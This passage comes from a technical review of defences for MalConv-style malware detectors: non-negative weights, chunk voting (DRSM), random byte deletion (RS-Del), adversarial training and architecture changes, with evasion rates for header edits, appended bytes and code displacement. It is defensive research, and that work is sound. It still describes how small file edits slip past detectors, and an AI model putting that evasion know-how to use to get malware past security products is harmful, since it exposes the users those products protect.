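where pₖ is the strongest response of filter k and uₖ its weight. The offset b is negative, so a file is benign by default and needs enough evidence of malware to cross the threshold. Since an added window never lowers pₖ and no weight is negative, the sum cannot fall.

Fleshman's team tested a non-negative version of MalConv on 1,000 malware files by adding an unused section filled with optimized bytes to each file. Only 0.6% of the files evaded it, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary MalConv. The same constraint completely stopped a similar attack on an n-gram model. Without the constraint, that model failed on every file once the team added the 41 most benign-looking byte sequences.

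The remaining 0.6% came from small files. The team found that MalConv had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware, perhaps because malware in the training set was shorter on average than benign files. Appended bytes replace padding, and random bytes worked as well as optimized ones. Under max-pooling, though, thousands of padding windows count no more than one, so the window where the program ends may matter more. Appended bytes overwrite part of that window and can lower its response.

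The constraint reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%, and the share of malware detected from 97.2% to 88.8%. A non-negative network cannot use evidence that a file is harmless, such as the signature directory or the traces of Microsoft's linker that Coull and Gardner found their deeper network used. Fleshman's team considered the loss acceptable because it was mostly missed malware, and a low false alarm rate is usually the priority for security products.

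However, the guarantee covers only additions. An attacker can still erase evidence of malware by overwriting existing bytes, and a non-negative network may be especially vulnerable to this. In tests by Saha and colleagues, the constraint cut the evasion rate for appended bytes from 82.5% to 23.5%. But it raised the rate from 16.5% to 58.5% for the 58-byte DOS header edit and from 26.5% to 58.5% for edits to PE header fields. Accuracy also fell, from 98.6% to 88.4%.

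The two header edits change different bytes but had the same evasion rate against the non-negative network, likely because both disturb MalConv's first window. If much of the evidence of malware comes from that window, little evidence remains once an edit removes it. The non-negative constraint may therefore make header reliance more harmful, although neither team traced which filters the edits affected.

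Cleaning and non-negative weights address different edits, so they could work together. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes detectors with guaranteed robustness as combining the two ideas, with a preprocessing step followed by a function that can only increase. Its experiments again show a trade-off between robustness and detection.

### Voting over chunks

A voting scheme limits the influence of every part of the file, so the defender does not need to know which bytes are suspect. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* uses a majority vote over 512-byte chunks, a form of de-randomized smoothing. The method classifies a fixed set of chunks instead of the random variations of an input that older smoothing methods use, so it can count the votes exactly.

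Suppose a 300,000-byte malware file is split into 586 chunks, of which 400 are classified as malware and 186 as benign. An attacker who rewrote the entire 1,024-byte header would control two chunks. At worst, both would change from malware to benign, and the majority vote would still be malware, by 398 to 188.

More generally, an attacker who controls k chunks can at most shift the result to 400 − k for "malware" and 186 + k against, so "malware" keeps its majority as long as k is no more than 106. A continuous stretch of 53,760 bytes is as long as 105 chunks and can touch at most 106, so no change to its contents can alter the verdict, wherever the stretch is.

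Appending 10,000 bytes would alter the last chunk and add 20 new ones. Even if all of them voted "benign", the result would be 399 to 207.

Saha's team used much larger chunks in their detector, DRSM, which divides MalConv's 2 MB input into 4 to 24 windows and treats a tie as malware. An edit smaller than a window can overlap two of them, so with eight windows a malware file needs at least a 6–2 vote for malware for the guarantee to hold. Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and by a large enough margin.

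The table gives accuracy on unaltered and certified files, then evasion rates for 200 malware files per detector. The larger DOS edit covers more of the area before the PE header than the 58-byte edit does.

| Detector | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | 58-byte edit | Larger DOS edit | PE header fields | Appended bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 98.6% | None | 16.5% | 49.5% | 26.5% | 82.5% |
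| DRSM, 4 windows | 98.2% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 41.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| DRSM, 8 windows | 97.8% | 40.9% | 12.0% | 41.5% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| DRSM, 12 windows | 95.9% | 46.2% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DRSM, 24 windows | 90.2% | 54.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The certified figures cover edits ranging from about 80 KB with 24 windows to about 250 KB with eight. Saha's team found that accuracy falls as the windows get smaller because each one is less likely to contain enough evidence for a stable vote. Twelve windows look like a reasonable compromise in this test, with an accuracy loss of 2.7 percentage points and an evasion rate of at most 5% for these four edits.

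With only four or eight windows, the header still has a lot of influence. The larger DOS edit lies entirely in the first window, so it can change only one vote. It evaded detection 41.5% of the time, so that vote must have been decisive in at least that share of files. A typical header takes up about 1 KB, and even with eight windows the first one is 256 KB long, so edits to the header fields should normally fall within one window. This counts against the suggestion by Saha's team that these edits work better against eight windows than four because they cover more windows.

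Short files may explain why the votes are so close. A 200 KB program fits in the first of the eight windows, and the other seven contain only padding, so they provide no information about the program. The scheme with 512-byte chunks avoids this problem because the number of chunks depends on the length of the file. It also lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The guarantee for a single continuous edit does not automatically cover many small edits spread across a file, because each may affect a different window. Code displacement, which makes such edits, evaded DRSM 42% of the time with four windows and 12.5% with 12, compared with 89.5% for MalConv. The vote has no gradient, so the attacks had to target the network that classifies individual windows. A better search might succeed more often, so these rates are less certain than the guarantees.

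### Voting over copies with deleted bytes

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random, classifies the copies with a MalConv trained on such copies, and takes a vote. The resulting verdict is guaranteed not to change under any combination of changed, inserted and deleted bytes up to a certain number, even if the edits are not next to each other.

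Suppose the detector deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, and an attacker has changed the 58 unused bytes of the DOS header. The detector deletes all 58 from a given copy with a probability of 0.995⁵⁸, or about 75%. The edit doesn't affect the votes from those copies, because the remaining bytes are the same as they would be without it. At worst, the edit changes the other 25% of votes. If 95% of copies of the original file would be classified as malware, at least 70% still would be after the edit.

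In general, if μ is the share of votes for "malware" and q the probability of deleting a byte, the verdict is safe against r edits as long as

μ − 1 + qʳ ≥ 0.5

Even a unanimous vote therefore guarantees the classification against only 138 edits when q is 99.5%. The detector cannot try every possible copy, so it estimates μ from 4,000 sampled copies, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

On the first of two datasets, this setting lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median guarantee was 137 bytes. Requiring fewer votes to flag a file can increase the guarantee for malware. One such setting raised the median to 578 bytes for malware but reduced it to 10 bytes for benign files, with false alarms still at 0.5%. This trade-off is sensible because attackers have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious.

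Accuracy fell much more on the second dataset, which came from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal. A deletion rate of 97% reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1% and could guarantee protection against edits of at most 22 bytes, too few to cover the 58-byte edit. A rate of 99% could guarantee protection up to 68 bytes, but accuracy dropped to 86.9%. The benign files in the first dataset all came from one Windows 7 installation with added software, so the second result is probably a better estimate of the accuracy loss in practice.

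The measured benefit against header edits was negligible because the ordinary MalConvs already resisted them. The 58-byte edit never evaded either version on either dataset, and edits to other header fields evaded the ordinary network at most 1% of the time. However, the attack could only query the detector, so an attacker with access to its gradients might have evaded the ordinary networks more often.

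The results for larger changes, which fall far outside the guarantee, were mixed:

| Change to the malware | Dataset | MalConv | With random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code displacement | First | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Code displacement | VirusTotal | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Optimized slack and overlay | First | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Optimized slack and overlay | VirusTotal | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Added benign sections | First | 99.2% | 54.1% |
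| Added benign sections | VirusTotal | 76.2% | 100% |

These tests used a deletion rate of 97%. The benign sections added a median of 2.1 MB, and their bytes outnumbered those of the original program in almost every copy. Huang's team compares this to padding a spam message with innocent words.

Random deletion should greatly reduce a network's ability to use header fields. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, only about five bytes of a 1,024-byte header survive in each copy, and a 500-byte window spans about 100,000 bytes of the original file. Huang's team suggests that the network may instead use the file's size or how often each byte value occurs. Those properties are harder to change with a small edit, but they are no more directly related to what makes a program malicious than header fields are.

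The method is also slow. With 1,000 copies, classifying a 1 MB file took about 9 to 10 seconds on a desktop computer. Nearly all of that time was spent deleting bytes, a step Huang's team had not optimized.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a smoothed classifier with an ordinary one on clean files and files with synthetic noise. Noise is a weaker test than a deliberate attack because random bytes rarely mislead even an ordinary MalConv.

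### Training on altered malware

In adversarial training, a network learns from altered malware that is correctly labelled. Lucas and colleagues started with a trained MalConv and continued training it on batches in which half the files were originals and half were altered to evade the current version of the network, so the alterations had to improve as the network did.

In the best cases, training a network on the same kind of change used to attack it reduced the evasion rate from 90% to 5% for code displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place code edits and from 84% to 30% for appended bytes. Training on random alterations helped much less. Random displacement lowered the rate only to 78%, compared with 13% for optimized displacement.

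How much ordinary detection fell depended on the alterations used in training. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the original network detected 96.1% of malware, and networks trained on displaced code detected 95.0% to 95.5%. But training on files with up to 5% appended content reduced detection to 17%. A network trained on only 1% additions resisted larger ones better and lost far less accuracy, although Saha and colleagues cite detection rates of 84% to 90% for that kind of training.

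Creating the altered files was also slow. Before Lucas's team made the process more efficient, one pass through the training data with in-place edits would have taken a single worker about 31 years. With faster code, fewer optimization rounds and more than 140 parallel workers, a pass took between one and ten days. A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), addresses this problem.

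None of these three alterations targets the DOS header, so the results do not show whether a network trained this way resists header edits. A fourth method, Greedy, is more relevant. It uses integrated gradients, with an empty file as the baseline, to find the bytes that most influence the verdict. It then overwrites up to 5% of the file, starting with those bytes, without trying to keep the program working. Header bytes should often be among the first to change, since individually they tend to have unusually large attributions. Training with Greedy is meant to make the network rely less on small groups of influential bytes, and it gave some protection against all three attacks.

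### Linking distant parts of a file

In 2020, Raff and colleagues redesigned MalConv to connect evidence in different windows, which the original could not do. They proposed a gate that uses a summary of the whole file to adjust the filter responses at each position. A suspicious header could then count for less if the rest of the program looked harmless.

Such links let the network use context, but they do not force it to rely less on the header or ensure robustness. In tests by Aryal's team, the more effective method of optimizing appended content evaded MalConv2, the successor from the same project, more often than it evaded the original MalConv.

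A transformer can also relate distant parts of its input. Eljamal and Hendawi introduced one in October 2026 that was more accurate than both networks they compared it with, but a network can be accurate on ordinary files and still rely heavily on headers.

*Adversarial EXEmples* offers some support for changing the architecture. The deeper network preserves more information about where patterns occur, and it resisted several edits that worked on MalConv. Training it on more data did not make it more robust. The benchmark by Ponte and colleagues also supports this change, although the deeper network's short input may explain part of its advantage.

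*Adversarial EXEmples* also proposes building expert knowledge into training through constraints or an additional penalty. For example, a penalty could discourage the network from giving weight to bytes that Windows ignores. This would reduce the reliance on headers, although the penalty would need to exclude useful PE header fields.

### Measuring header weight after a defence

The tests of DRSM and RS-Del cover accuracy, guarantees and evasion rates, but not each file region's share of attribution. Perasso and colleagues published such shares in 2025, but only for two networks without any of these defences. These results therefore do not show how much a defence lowers the header's share.

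If the attribution measurement were repeated after input cleaning, other cleaned programs would be better baselines than an empty file. Cleaning makes the 58 unused DOS header bytes the same in every program, but they could still receive a large attribution when compared with an empty file.

Integrated gradients are difficult to apply to voting detectors because a count of votes has no useful gradient. When adapting attacks to their detector, Huang's team solved this problem by averaging the network's scores for the copies instead of counting its verdicts. Averaging would also let integrated gradients trace the average score back to the original bytes. For chunk voting, the number of chunks the header occupies already gives the limit on its influence, but attributions within the other chunks could show whether their votes depend on code, data or filler.
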